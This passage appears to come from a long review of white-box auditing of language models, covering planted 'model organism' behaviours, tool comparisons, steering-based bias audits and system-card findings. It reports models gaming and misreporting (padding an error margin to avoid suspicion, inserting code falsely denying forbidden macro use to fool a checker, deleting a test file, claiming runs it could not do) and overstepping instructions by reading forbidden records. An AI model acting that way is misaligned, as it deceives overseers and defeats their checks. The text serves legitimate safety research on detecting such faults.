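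The tools changed the predictor's verdict on roughly 8–16% of claims, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The tool made the predictor more likely to predict no effect, but no better at telling the two kinds of edit apart.

Some individual readings were useful, but not all. When a user asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma recommended one that cannot generate text. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor correctly judged that a reminder to reply in natural language would not help. In another case, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had not named, because it had copied the name from a default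 setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

### Why the tools did not help

According to Karvonen and colleagues, the problem is that the tools' output almost never connects the suspected cause with the behaviour. Choosing better tokens would not have solved this, because even when the researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions at every token, they found an explicit statement of the cause for only 1.2% of the claims where the edit mattered.

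Weaker hints were common but mostly repeated what the conversation already showed. At least one description supported the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction made from the conversation changed the AUROC by 0.001.

This is roughly what one would expect, because the tools show which information is present, while the claims concern which information the model uses. The researchers suggest that finding causes may require access to the weights or to the model's circuits, though the information may also be in the activations, where a better tool could find it. They did not test gradient-based tools, which did best in *Pando*. Computing a gradient on the original prompt changes nothing in the model, so it seems compatible with their rule that tools may only read.

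After being fine-tuned on thousands of these claims about itself, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. So there is no sign that Qwen was drawing on its own internals, since both models could have learned what they needed from the record of Qwen's behaviour.

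### Whether predicting edits is a fair test

The read-only rule, which excludes steering and patching, suits this experiment, but an auditor would not have to follow it. They would not need the prediction either, because running the edit takes only 30 more replies.

Karvonen and colleagues accept this and defend the test as a proxy. Developers most want interpretability when they have no other way to check the answer, for example to learn whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues sensibly argue that a tool deserves less trust in those cases if it can't identify causes when the answer is known. The null result should therefore lower confidence in explanations that rest on these three tools alone.

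But the test cases come from CHIVE, a black-box procedure that found, explained and verified each behaviour through text. Each behaviour also had to be common and have a clear trigger in the prompt. The set therefore can't include a behaviour that defeats a black-box audit. The results are good evidence about uplift on behaviour that questioning can already explain, but much weaker evidence about uplift on other behaviour.

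The test also gives the predictor both the behaviour and a suspected cause, whereas an auditor has to think of them. Defenders of interpretability often say the tools are most useful at this stage, for suggesting hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. In the case of a model that ignored a rigged calculator, both Claude models named the published cause first in every attempt.

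The researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, the result suggests that once someone has noticed a strange behaviour, possible explanations are easy to find and the hard part is choosing between them. It is weaker evidence about how hard it is to notice the behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues agree that the tools may help with that.

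### A bias audit that steers the model

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested ordinary released models for bias using the kind of intervention that CHIVE excluded. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on four simulated decisions: a criminal verdict and sentence, a credit rating, a university admission and a medical diagnosis. They also tested models specialised in law, finance and medicine on the relevant tasks.

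Their black-box baseline changed the text. For credit, it added the applicant's gender, male or female, to each of 1,000 loan applications. For the criminal cases, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, written in either African American or mainstream white American English. The bias score is the difference in average outcome between the two groups.

The white-box version removed any explicit mention of the attribute and changed the activations instead:

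*h*′ = *h* − ρ*v̂* + λ*v*.

Here *v* is a steering vector for gender or race, and *v̂* is the same vector with length 1. The number ρ measures how far the activation already lies along that direction, relative to neutral text, so subtracting ρ*v̂* removes the gender or race signal that came from the prompt. For gender, λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The researchers scaled *v* so that this range roughly matches the variation the model shows on ordinary gendered text. The bias score is the slope of the outcome against λ. A slope of −5 means raising λ by 1 lowers the probability of a bad credit rating by 5 percentage points.

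In the table, a negative credit score means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men. A positive conviction score means it convicted Black defendants more often than white ones. The last law and finance models listed are the specialised ones.

| Decision and model | Original black-box test | Alternative black-box test | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
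| Credit, Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Credit, Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |
| Conviction, Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 |
| Conviction, Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 |
| Conviction, Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 |
| Conviction, Saul 7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 |

Steering scores indicated substantial bias in several places where the original black-box test showed little, but on admissions and medical questions, most scores from both methods were below 1 point. The two methods' scores are not directly comparable in size because the black-box score is the gap between two groups, while the steering score is the change per unit of λ, and going from fully masculine to fully feminine takes two units.

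#### Checking the result

To test whether the credit result reflected a real risk, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the statement of gender with first names from US birth records. The alternative credit scores in the table come from the most strongly gendered names. For Llama, they are much closer to the steering scores than the original scores were, and for Fin-Llama3, their sign is the opposite of the original result's and matches steering. This is good evidence that steering had detected something real.

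The name-changing result is also evidence that steering was not needed, because changing a name is a black-box test. The steering result gave the researchers reason to look harder, and better-chosen text then exposed much the same bias. The effect also depended on names strongly associated with one gender. When the researchers included names with a slightly weaker association, Llama's score shrank from −4.26 to −1.26, so the steering score may overstate the effect on a typical applicant. Names can also suggest age or ethnicity, which makes them an imperfect test of gender bias.

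A further check measured how much of the variation in credit ratings came from other facts, such as credit history. Steering changed the share from each of the five most influential facts by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names. Steering therefore seems to have had little effect on the rest of the decision. Neither check steered the models with an unrelated vector of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect any such vector produces.

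The conviction results are harder to accept. In the alternative test, the prompt stated the defendant's race, and all four models then convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points. Black-box testing therefore found a large bias, but in the opposite direction to the one found by steering. Cyberey and colleagues argue that the conflict between the two text-based tests suggests such tests are unreliable, and note that steering vectors built from two different datasets showed bias in the same direction. But the two vectors gave scores of 19.66 and 4.62 for Saul, the legal model, and since both come from the same method, they could both be wrong even where their results match.

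A simpler reading is that these models respond differently when a prompt states someone's race than when the person's dialect suggests it. Both responses affect how a model would treat people, and which matters more depends on what users write. An auditor who relied on the steering score alone would have predicted the wrong direction for every prompt that states the defendant's race.

### White-box evidence in release audits

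A developer deciding whether to release a model also doesn't know in advance what an audit should find. Anthropic reported white-box evidence in several 2026 system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, described the widest range of uses for white-box methods.

During training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and flagged those in which sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception or unsafe behaviour were unusually active. In one flagged transcript, the model was searching the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. This white-box monitoring sometimes led Anthropic to correct problems in the training process. However, the misconduct in the published examples is visible in the transcripts themselves, so a person or model that read them all could have found it, though more slowly.

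More often, the white-box readings suggested a motive for conduct that was already known. An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a bad query that returned the answer to its task anyway. It used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the leak was an accident. The cover-up was clear without white-box readings, because the model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

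Other readings concerned thoughts that the model never wrote down. In one transcript, the model used macros after being told not to, then added a line of code declaring that it had not. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the line was there to fool an automatic checker. Anthropic did not test whether this reasoning had influenced the output. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file. The descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but no independent evidence established which method was correct.

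In the strongest use of white-box access, Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with being tested or monitored in an early version of the model, as it had in the earlier test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used unrelated vectors as a control. The model misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests, but still less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. This supported Anthropic's existing conclusion that the model was its best-aligned so far. The experiment would be hard to run with prompts alone, because any new prompt might also look like a test.

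White-box methods were less useful for explaining why some misbehaviour had increased during training. Anthropic struggled to trace the increase to particular internal changes, but in some cases a plain text search of the training data, which is a form of outside-the-box access, found examples that had rewarded it. Anthropic kept the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability, rather than because of white-box findings.

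In June, Anthropic based its public statement that Claude Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour on an automated behavioural assessment. It reviewed its next models more systematically with white-box methods. In July, it used an investigator agent with a natural-language autoencoder to look for places where descriptions of Claude Opus 5's activations differed from what the model had written. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, described the same method.

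In one example from September, the model claimed that a new strategy for a computer game had won "in my runs", although it could not run code. The false claim was detectable from the conversation, and the autoencoder's descriptions added evidence that it was a lie and not a mistake. Anthropic found about a dozen such patterns, judged them similar to those in earlier models, and did not regard any as a sign of significant misalignment.

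The review could hardly have overturned a clean result from the behavioural tests, because the agent examined only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The check for sandbagging used no white-box method. A grader read 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities and found no signs of deliberate underperformance. In the UK AISI game, the auditors cleared Cedar by reading transcripts.

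In 2026, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents were evidence about what models had done, not about their activations.

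## How the training of test models changes what the tools find

Researchers usually make a model organism by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples that all concern one behaviour. A developer's ordinary training covers thousands of subjects. If narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations in a way that ordinary training does not, a white-box tool could do well on model organisms and still miss a fault that nobody planted.

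### The mark that narrow fine-tuning leaves

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested for such a mark in 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, sport or money, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats. The researchers took each model's average activation difference on unrelated texts and read it with Patchscope, as described earlier. Between 20% and 80% of the 20 highest-ranked tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning.

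They gave an investigator agent built on GPT-5 these readings and the model's replies with and without the difference added to its activations. A black-box agent got only ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts. Both agents could also send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original. A grader scored their descriptions of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Extra prompts | Found the broad subject (2 or more) | Found most of the details (4 or more) |
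|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This uplift is large, and access to the reference model cannot explain it, because the black-box agent had that access too. But the black-box agent could only chat. Letting the model continue raw text exposed the behaviour more than 80% of the time on the AuditBench models that learned from documents, so a black-box agent that could also do this would probably have closed much of the gap.

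The likely cause of the mark is overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, the researchers reset the fine-tuned model's activation *h* to the original model's value *h*₀, but only along the direction of the average difference:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − *h*₀)·*d̂*) *d̂*,

where *d̂* is the average difference scaled to length 1. The models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well. Two of the three models also predicted ordinary web text better, which fits the idea that the constant signal helps only with the fine-tuning data. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, resetting the activation along other directions also did harm, so the web-text result is hard to interpret.

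Of the broader kinds of training, ordinary chat training left little or no trace in the activation differences, and training on a specialised field left a partial one. The signal from narrow training was strong enough that the agent did about as well when the researchers used a reference model from before any chat training, even though the difference then included everything that chat training had changed. Narrowly trained models are therefore unusually easy targets for a tool that reads activation differences.

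Adding unrelated web text to the fine-tuning data weakened the signal. With 40,000 documents about the false facts, adding 4,000 unrelated texts reduced the signal substantially, and with 40,000 unrelated texts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 unrelated texts eliminated the signal, but the training also instilled the false facts less strongly. The tool may therefore have failed partly because there was less behaviour to find. Testing this requires models that show a behaviour equally strongly but learned it in different ways.

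### One behaviour, seven recipes

Szablewski and colleagues built such a set by training two base models to show the three harmless behaviours described earlier, which concern cakes, Italian food and submarines. The main base model was OLMo-2-1B, whose developers have published all of its training data. The other was Google's Gemma 3 1B.

Six of the seven recipes fine-tune a finished model. They use DPO on pairs of replies, SFT on example conversations, or SFT on synthetic documents. Each method has one version with only relevant data and one that adds an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, changes the data in OLMo's original DPO stage, which had 378,301 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers rewrote or added pairs amounting to less than 2.5% of that set and reran the whole stage, with no separate fine-tuning step. This imitates a fault that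 enters through a small part of a developer's own data. For Gemma, they could only add the OLMo stage on top of the finished model, which is a weaker imitation.

Of the 61 test models, 42 cover every combination of three behaviours, seven training recipes and two base models. Another 14 repeat the cake models with the training data in a different order, which changed the results little. The other five teach the submarine habit from different data.

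#### Matching expression rates

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all recipes for a behaviour produced roughly the same expression rate. Without this step, a tool might seem to work better on one recipe only because that recipe had instilled the behaviour more strongly. They measured the rate on 435 relevant prompts, with another language model judging each reply. These are the rates for the OLMo models in the main comparison.

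| Behaviour | Unmodified OLMo | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The recipes needed very different amounts of data to produce similar effects. For Italian food, 224 synthetic documents had about the same effect as the full integrated run, in which some 4,500 pairs contained the preference. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the trained models showed their behaviour only 0.14% of the time on average.

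The match is closer for some behaviours than for others. A gap of five percentage points hardly matters when a model mentions submarines three-quarters of the time. But the most strongly affected Italian-food model showed its preference more than 1.5 times as often as the least affected one, so some of the differences between those models may still come from the strength of the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that a single rate cannot capture everything about how a model behaves.

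#### The black-box check

The models also had to pass a simple black-box check. The researchers gave a language model each test model's replies to 20 unrelated prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, and had it guess what was unusual about the test model without telling it the behaviour. For most models, the guesses scored close to the minimum. Guesses about the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents scored much higher, so the researchers excluded those models, their Gemma counterparts and any students trained on them from the main results.

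Passing this check is much easier than defeating a black-box audit, because the language model could not ask questions and the researchers had chosen prompts that would not trigger the behaviour. An auditor who asked 20 questions about war would see submarines in about 15 of the replies, compared with about four from the unmodified model. The experiment therefore cannot show whether white-box methods are needed to audit these models, but it does show how much a tool's success depends on how researchers planted the behaviour.

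### Rankings that do not transfer

Szablewski and colleagues applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, usually to the difference between each model and the last version that all the models shared. For the oracles and steering, an investigator who did not know the behaviour had to name it. For the two lenses, a judge who did know it picked out the relevant words among the 100 most likely tokens, and the score was the total probability of those words. A high lens score therefore means only that the evidence was present, and an auditor might not have recognised it.

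The table gives the logit-lens scores for the OLMo models, taking the better of the last two layers.

| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.11% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
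| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | Left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | Left out |

A different training recipe scores highest for each behaviour. Training on documents made the cake facts by far the easiest to read but left almost no sign of the preference for Italian food. Many of the smallest scores are no higher than those the researchers got when they applied the judge for one behaviour to models with a different behaviour, so their order means little.

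The choice of layer can matter as much as the training recipe. The 68.7% for submarines comes from OLMo's last layer. One layer earlier, the same model scored 0.33%, the lowest of the five. An auditor who did not know the answer would have no obvious way to tell which layer to trust.

Integrated DPO produced low scores more consistently than the other recipes. With activation oracles and steering, its score was the lowest or second-lowest in nearly every comparison, on both base models. It is also the recipe closest to a developer's own training, so its result is the most worrying for white-box auditing. It still imitates that training only partly, because a real fault could enter at any stage and Szablewski and colleagues changed only one. They expect faults from earlier stages to be even harder to find.

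Sparse autoencoders did so poorly that the researchers left them out of the main results. Of 12 Gemma models, only one scored above the noise on unrelated prompts, and only barely (0.062 against 0.057). The autoencoder did better on prompts about war or food, especially for submarines, but an auditor would need some idea of what to look for to choose those prompts.

#### Students of trained models

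The researchers trained another 96 models by distillation. For each one, an existing model organism (the teacher) answered relevant prompts, and a clean model (the student) learned to imitate the answers. OLMo models taught Gemma students and Gemma models taught OLMo students, because a student that shares its teacher's origin can pick up the teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data. The researchers again matched expression rates, here between each student and its teacher.

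Investigators using activation oracles named the behaviour correctly 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for students of trained teachers. The students' average was lower for every behaviour and both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. Among students, the rate was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from conversations, 21.7% when it had learned from documents and 5.6% when it had learned by DPO.

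One possible explanation is that the original fine-tuning data have an unnatural style, which the tools detect along with the behaviour. The student is never trained on those data and learns the behaviour only from the teacher's normal writing. If this is right, the tools succeeded on directly trained models partly because of the style of the training data.

However, distillation alone did not make models hard to read. Some teachers were ordinary models that had only been instructed to show the behaviour, and their students were among the easiest to read. Those students also showed the behaviour more often where it did not belong, and some revealed it in ordinary replies, so the comparison is confounded. The result matters because AuditBench made its conversation-trained models in much the same way.

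Students of DPO-trained teachers appeal to test builders because they take little compute to produce. A fine-tuning run took one older processor about half an hour, while an integrated DPO run took four high-end processors about four hours. Students of teachers fine-tuned after the developer's own training scored 6.0% on average, below the 10.8% for integrated DPO.

#### Unrelated data, other data and another base model

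Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it substantially lowered the success rate in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. The average success rate fell by 17.4 percentage points for students of conversation-trained teachers and rose by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers.

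This conflicts with *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which found that much smaller amounts of unrelated text made the signal harder to read. That study kept the number of relevant documents fixed, so adding other text could weaken the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour at the same strength, which may explain part of the conflict. Doing so sometimes took much more training. For cake facts, the mixed DPO model was trained on 13,504 examples and the unmixed one on 2,688. The extra training on the behaviour could have restored any signal the unrelated data removed. The conflict is also smaller with the logit lens, which both studies used. Many of the logit lens scores were too low to compare, but among the rest, models trained on mixed data tended to be somewhat harder to read.

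Changing only the source of the training data also affected the results. For the submarine habit, the researchers first trained models on rewritten replies from existing collections of conversations. They then trained a second set on examples that a language model had written from scratch, and again matched the expression rates. The logit lens and steering generally revealed the habit less clearly in the second set, though the size of the difference varied a good deal, and the ranking of the training recipes changed.

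For some behaviours, the ranking of the training recipes depended on the base model. With activation oracles and steering, the rankings on OLMo and Gemma were similar for the Italian food behaviour, clearly different for the cake one, and somewhere in between for the submarine one.

#### With and without a reference model

The logit lens lost most of its signal without a reference model. The submarine model that scored 68.7% with a reference model scored 0.0012% on the same layer when the lens was applied to raw activations, and no OLMo model reached 0.1% on any layer tested. Activation oracles applied to raw activations gave nearly the same result for every Italian-food recipe, although the results had differed greatly between recipes when a reference model was used.

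An auditor may also need the right reference model. When the researchers replaced the common ancestor with a sibling that had gone through the same DPO stage without the planted behaviour, activation oracles and steering often gave similar results, but the logit lens gave quite different ones. Since many auditors will have neither model, the scores without a reference model are probably the better guide to how well the tools would work in an audit of a new model.

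### Damage to the model itself

A training recipe can also make a test unrealistic by damaging the model. Wang and colleagues propose checking every model organism against three criteria.

- Behaviour: the model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not when someone removes it.
- Capability: the model still knows roughly what its base model knows, as measured by a multiple-choice test called MMLU, and still chats as well, as measured by MT-Bench, in which another model grades its replies.
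- Naturalness: the model's written reasoning and its activations carry no obvious sign of the fine-tuning.

For written reasoning, a judge sees solutions to school mathematics problems from the test model and its base, then guesses which of the two wrote a new solution. If *a* is the share of correct guesses, the score is 2(1 − *a*), capped at 1, so the model scores 1 when the judge does no better than chance. For activations, the score is the share of Patchscope tokens that are unrelated to the planted behaviour. All 11 earlier works that Wang and colleagues reviewed measured the behaviour, but none fully measured chat quality.

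#### The models in *Pando*

They applied these checks to 80 of *Pando*'s car-buying models, all from the group that never explained their answers. The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's, with larger drops for more complex rules. Their reasoning scored only 0.47 for naturalness, meaning the judge recognised it about 77% of the time, but their activations looked almost entirely natural.

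Wang and colleagues then taught the same 80 rules to fresh copies of the base model with DPO instead of SFT, and required each copy to follow its rule at least 95% of the time. Knowledge, chat quality and reasoning moved closer to the base model's. The judge now recognised the reasoning only 53–58% of the time.

The damage raises a doubt about *Pando*'s comparison of tools. A model that can no longer chat may also be unable to explain itself, which would handicap a black-box auditor and make white-box tools look better than they are. One of the released models gave no reasons when prompted for them. However, when the researchers reran nine methods on both sets of models, the repairs did not predict any change in how well elicited explanations worked, so there is no general sign that damage held back the black-box method.

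The logit lens was the method most clearly related to the repairs. Beyond the effect of the rule's depth, changes in the four scores accounted for 25% of the variation in how much its accuracy changed between the two versions of a model. The logit lens tended to improve most in models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. In one model whose rule depended heavily on a car's brand, "BMW" appeared among the ten most likely tokens 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterwards, across six cars that the rule rejected. The agent's accuracy rose from 56% to about 75%.

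A simpler version of this analysis shows that such a relationship can mislead. Among the 80 original models, the more capable ones were easier to audit with almost every method, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for the complexity of the rules. Simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when a model learns them. The more capable models were therefore easier to audit even for an agent that saw only ten examples and never used the model.

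Comparing the two versions of each model removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. If a rule is so simple that every agent already finds it, the agents can't improve, and teaching the model that rule probably did little damage to repair. That alone could cause larger gains to appear alongside larger repairs. But it would affect most of the methods similarly, and most showed no such pattern, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result for the logit lens.

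#### Medical models and the recommendations

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Of 603 candidates, 163 showed their bias reliably enough to use. For all three biases, DPO preserved more of the base model than SFT did, with the largest difference in medical knowledge.

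They therefore recommend DPO over SFT. They also recommend merging the fine-tuned model with its base by averaging the weights:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *q* *W*₁,

where *W*₀ stands for the base model's weights and *W*₁ for the fine-tuned model's. A lower *q* makes the model more like its base. In one model biased by age, lowering *q* to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning improved.

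Their third recommendation is not to mix in ordinary chat data without a specific reason. This contradicts *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which advises researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour. In the medical models, chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up habits such as using bullet points. The activations of the unmixed models already scored at least 0.989 for naturalness, so chat data could hardly improve them. The best choice probably depends on how the model is trained. Training on synthetic documents can leave strong traces in the activations, and unrelated data may be worth adding there, although it did not help with the cake models from Szablewski and colleagues. About a quarter of the Patchscope tokens for those models were about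 baking, with or without the unrelated data.

An audit of the medical models adds some evidence on uplift. The agent could question the model and read its reasoning, and in some runs it also had honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools helped it find the racial bias but tended to make the age bias harder to find. The models had mentioned race in their reasoning in 79% of the biased answers and age in only 9%. So the white-box tools helped only with the bias that was usually visible in the models' reasoning.

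In one run on an age-biased model, a steered reply mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the question, and the agent used its whole budget investigating a supposed preference for lithium. With black-box access alone, the agents used only 3.4 of their 15 turns on average, so an auditor that asked more questions might have found the age bias.

### Does realism make a model harder to read?

The two studies seem to disagree. Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often makes a behaviour harder to read. Wang and colleagues reran part of the same audit on 19 of those OLMo models and found the opposite for the logit lens, which revealed more when a model stayed closer to its base. Within each behaviour, the rank correlation between the lens score and closeness to the base model was 0.76 for closeness in general knowledge, 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for the naturalness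 of the model's reasoning.

One uses "realism" to mean how the behaviour entered the model, and the other uses it to mean how much of the base model remains. A model trained by integrated DPO is realistic in both senses, so it can be hard to read with one tool and comparatively easy to read with another without contradiction.

The tools also take different inputs. The main results of Szablewski and colleagues come from activation differences, while the correlation appears only when the logit lens is applied to a model's raw activations. A recipe that changes the model less may leave a smaller difference to find, yet preserve the model's ability to represent the relevant words. With activation differences, the correlations between the logit lens results and the three measures were weak, between 0.16 and roughly zero for the two capability measures. For activation oracles, with or without a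 reference model, the correlations were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

The low scores are a stronger reason for caution. Without a reference model, the relevant words received less than 0.1% of the probability, and Szablewski and colleagues found that such readings from the middle layer were no higher than noise. For the submarine models, the most frequent "relevant" token was "/sub", which could just as well come from a web address or code. One model can score higher than another on such a measure without revealing anything an auditor would notice.

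The correlation also largely reflects the difference between DPO and SFT. The nine models trained with DPO usually scored higher than the other ten on knowledge, chat quality and the lens score. So something about DPO other than keeping the model close to its base could have made the behaviour more readable. For example, DPO trains on pairs of replies that differ mainly in the planted behaviour, which might leave a cleaner representation of it.

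The results from the medical models are mixed. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender or age bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (correlations of −0.40 for gender and −0.49 for age). Wang and colleagues state that their evidence is correlational and does not show that staying close to the base model makes a behaviour easier to read.

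An experimenter could test this directly by merging. They would take one fine-tuned model, lower *q* in small steps as long as the expression rate holds steady, and run the same tools at each step. The recipe, data and behaviour would stay the same, so any change in the readings would come from moving the model towards its base.

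## How many models, training recipes and seeds a conclusion needs

The merging experiment, if run on one fine-tuned model, would show how that model's readings change as it moves towards its base model. An experimenter would have to repeat it on other models to draw general conclusions, and this is true of every comparison of auditing tools.

Testing the impossibility claim about a particular model takes almost no repetition, because one successful question refutes it. But a claim about how often a tool works, or how much it adds, describes an average, so its reliability depends on what the researchers averaged over.

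### What can vary

The table lists what researchers can repeat, roughly from the smallest unit to the largest.

| Level | What changes in a repeat | What the studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | The random choices in one audit | 16 runs per model and tool in AuditBench |
| Prompt sample | The texts on which a tool reads the model | 20 texts for the activation oracles of Szablewski and colleagues |
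| Tool seed | The random start of the tool's own training | One ready-made set of autoencoders per study |
| Training seed | The random choices made while planting the behaviour | In *Pando*, a new seed only for models that failed to learn their rule |
| Data order | The order of the training examples | Three orders for the cake models |
| Recipe | The objective, data and procedure | Four in AuditBench, seven for the cake models |
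| Behaviour | What the researchers plant | 14 in AuditBench |
| Base model | The model that receives the behaviour | One in AuditBench's main results |
| Auditor model | The model that investigates | Only Claude Haiku 4.5 in AuditBench |

A training seed usually fixes the data order, among other things, but researchers can also vary the order alone. The auditor model doesn't really belong in the hierarchy, since a different auditor could investigate the same models.

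Even a single text can affect a result. When Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles with a judge meant for a different behaviour, they found a false-match rate as high as 6.4% on one layer. Almost all of these false matches came from one text about a dystopian future of intelligent machines, so another sample of 20 texts might have produced hardly any.

### Why more runs do not replace more models

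If a tool exposes the hidden behaviour in 16 of 16 runs on one model, that is strong evidence that the tool works on that model. But it is only one observation about whether the tool works on other models, and more runs on the first model would not change that. Anthropic's success rates of 13% and 42% for its automated auditors have this limitation because both come from the same model.

To put numbers on this, suppose researchers plant *B* behaviours in *M* models each and audit every model *R* times. Each result is the overall average plus an effect of the behaviour, an effect of the particular model and an effect of chance in that run. If these effects are independent, with variances σ_B², σ_M² and σ_R², the variance of the average over all runs is

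σ_B²/*B* + σ_M²/(*BM*) + σ_R²/(*BMR*).

Only the last term contains *R*. With unlimited runs it disappears, and the other two stay exactly as they were.

AuditBench has *B* = 14, *M* = 4 and *R* = 16, or 896 runs per tool. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. If the 896 runs were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true average) would be 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval would extend about 3 points either way.

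But 64 runs share each behaviour. If the results of any two of these have a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (64 − 1) × 0.3 = 19.9, so the 896 runs give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error is then 7.1 points, and the interval extends about 14 points either way.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. With chat alone, the agent identified the animal-welfare models in 60 of 64 runs and the models that defer to mistaken users in 17 of 64. Even if the other 12 behaviours were equally easy to find, those two counts would imply a correlation of about 0.11, which would make the 896 runs worth about 114 independent runs. The other behaviours were not equally easy to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues report that chat alone reliably exposed flattery but rarely exposed favouritism towards Anthropic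 researchers.

Under the same assumption, and if all the correlation is due to the behaviours, testing more behaviours would reduce the standard error more than adding runs per model. One run per model, or 56 runs in all, would give a standard error of 8.8 points. Sixteen runs per model, or 896 in all, would reduce it to 7.1, and unlimited runs only to 7.0. Spreading the 896 runs over 56 behaviours, with four runs per model, would reduce it to 3.7.

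The formula still understates the uncertainty in AuditBench's results because it treats each behaviour's four models as a fresh draw. AuditBench used the same four recipes for every behaviour, so an effect that a recipe has on all behaviours is averaged over only four recipes, not 56 models. These effects appear large. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest recipe and 22.2% on the hardest. The choice of base model adds further uncertainty, which can't be estimated or reduced by averaging when there is only one base model.

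The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are not a random sample of the faults that ordinary training produces, and no formula can correct for how the researchers chose them. Sheshadri and colleagues also say that nobody knows which training recipes best approximate the difficulty of auditing future models, which is a good reason to report results for each recipe separately instead of relying on an equally weighted average.

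### Comparing tools on the same models

The 14-point margin applies to a single success rate. A comparison of two tools can be much more precise if both are tested on the same models, because a model that is hard to audit lowers both scores.

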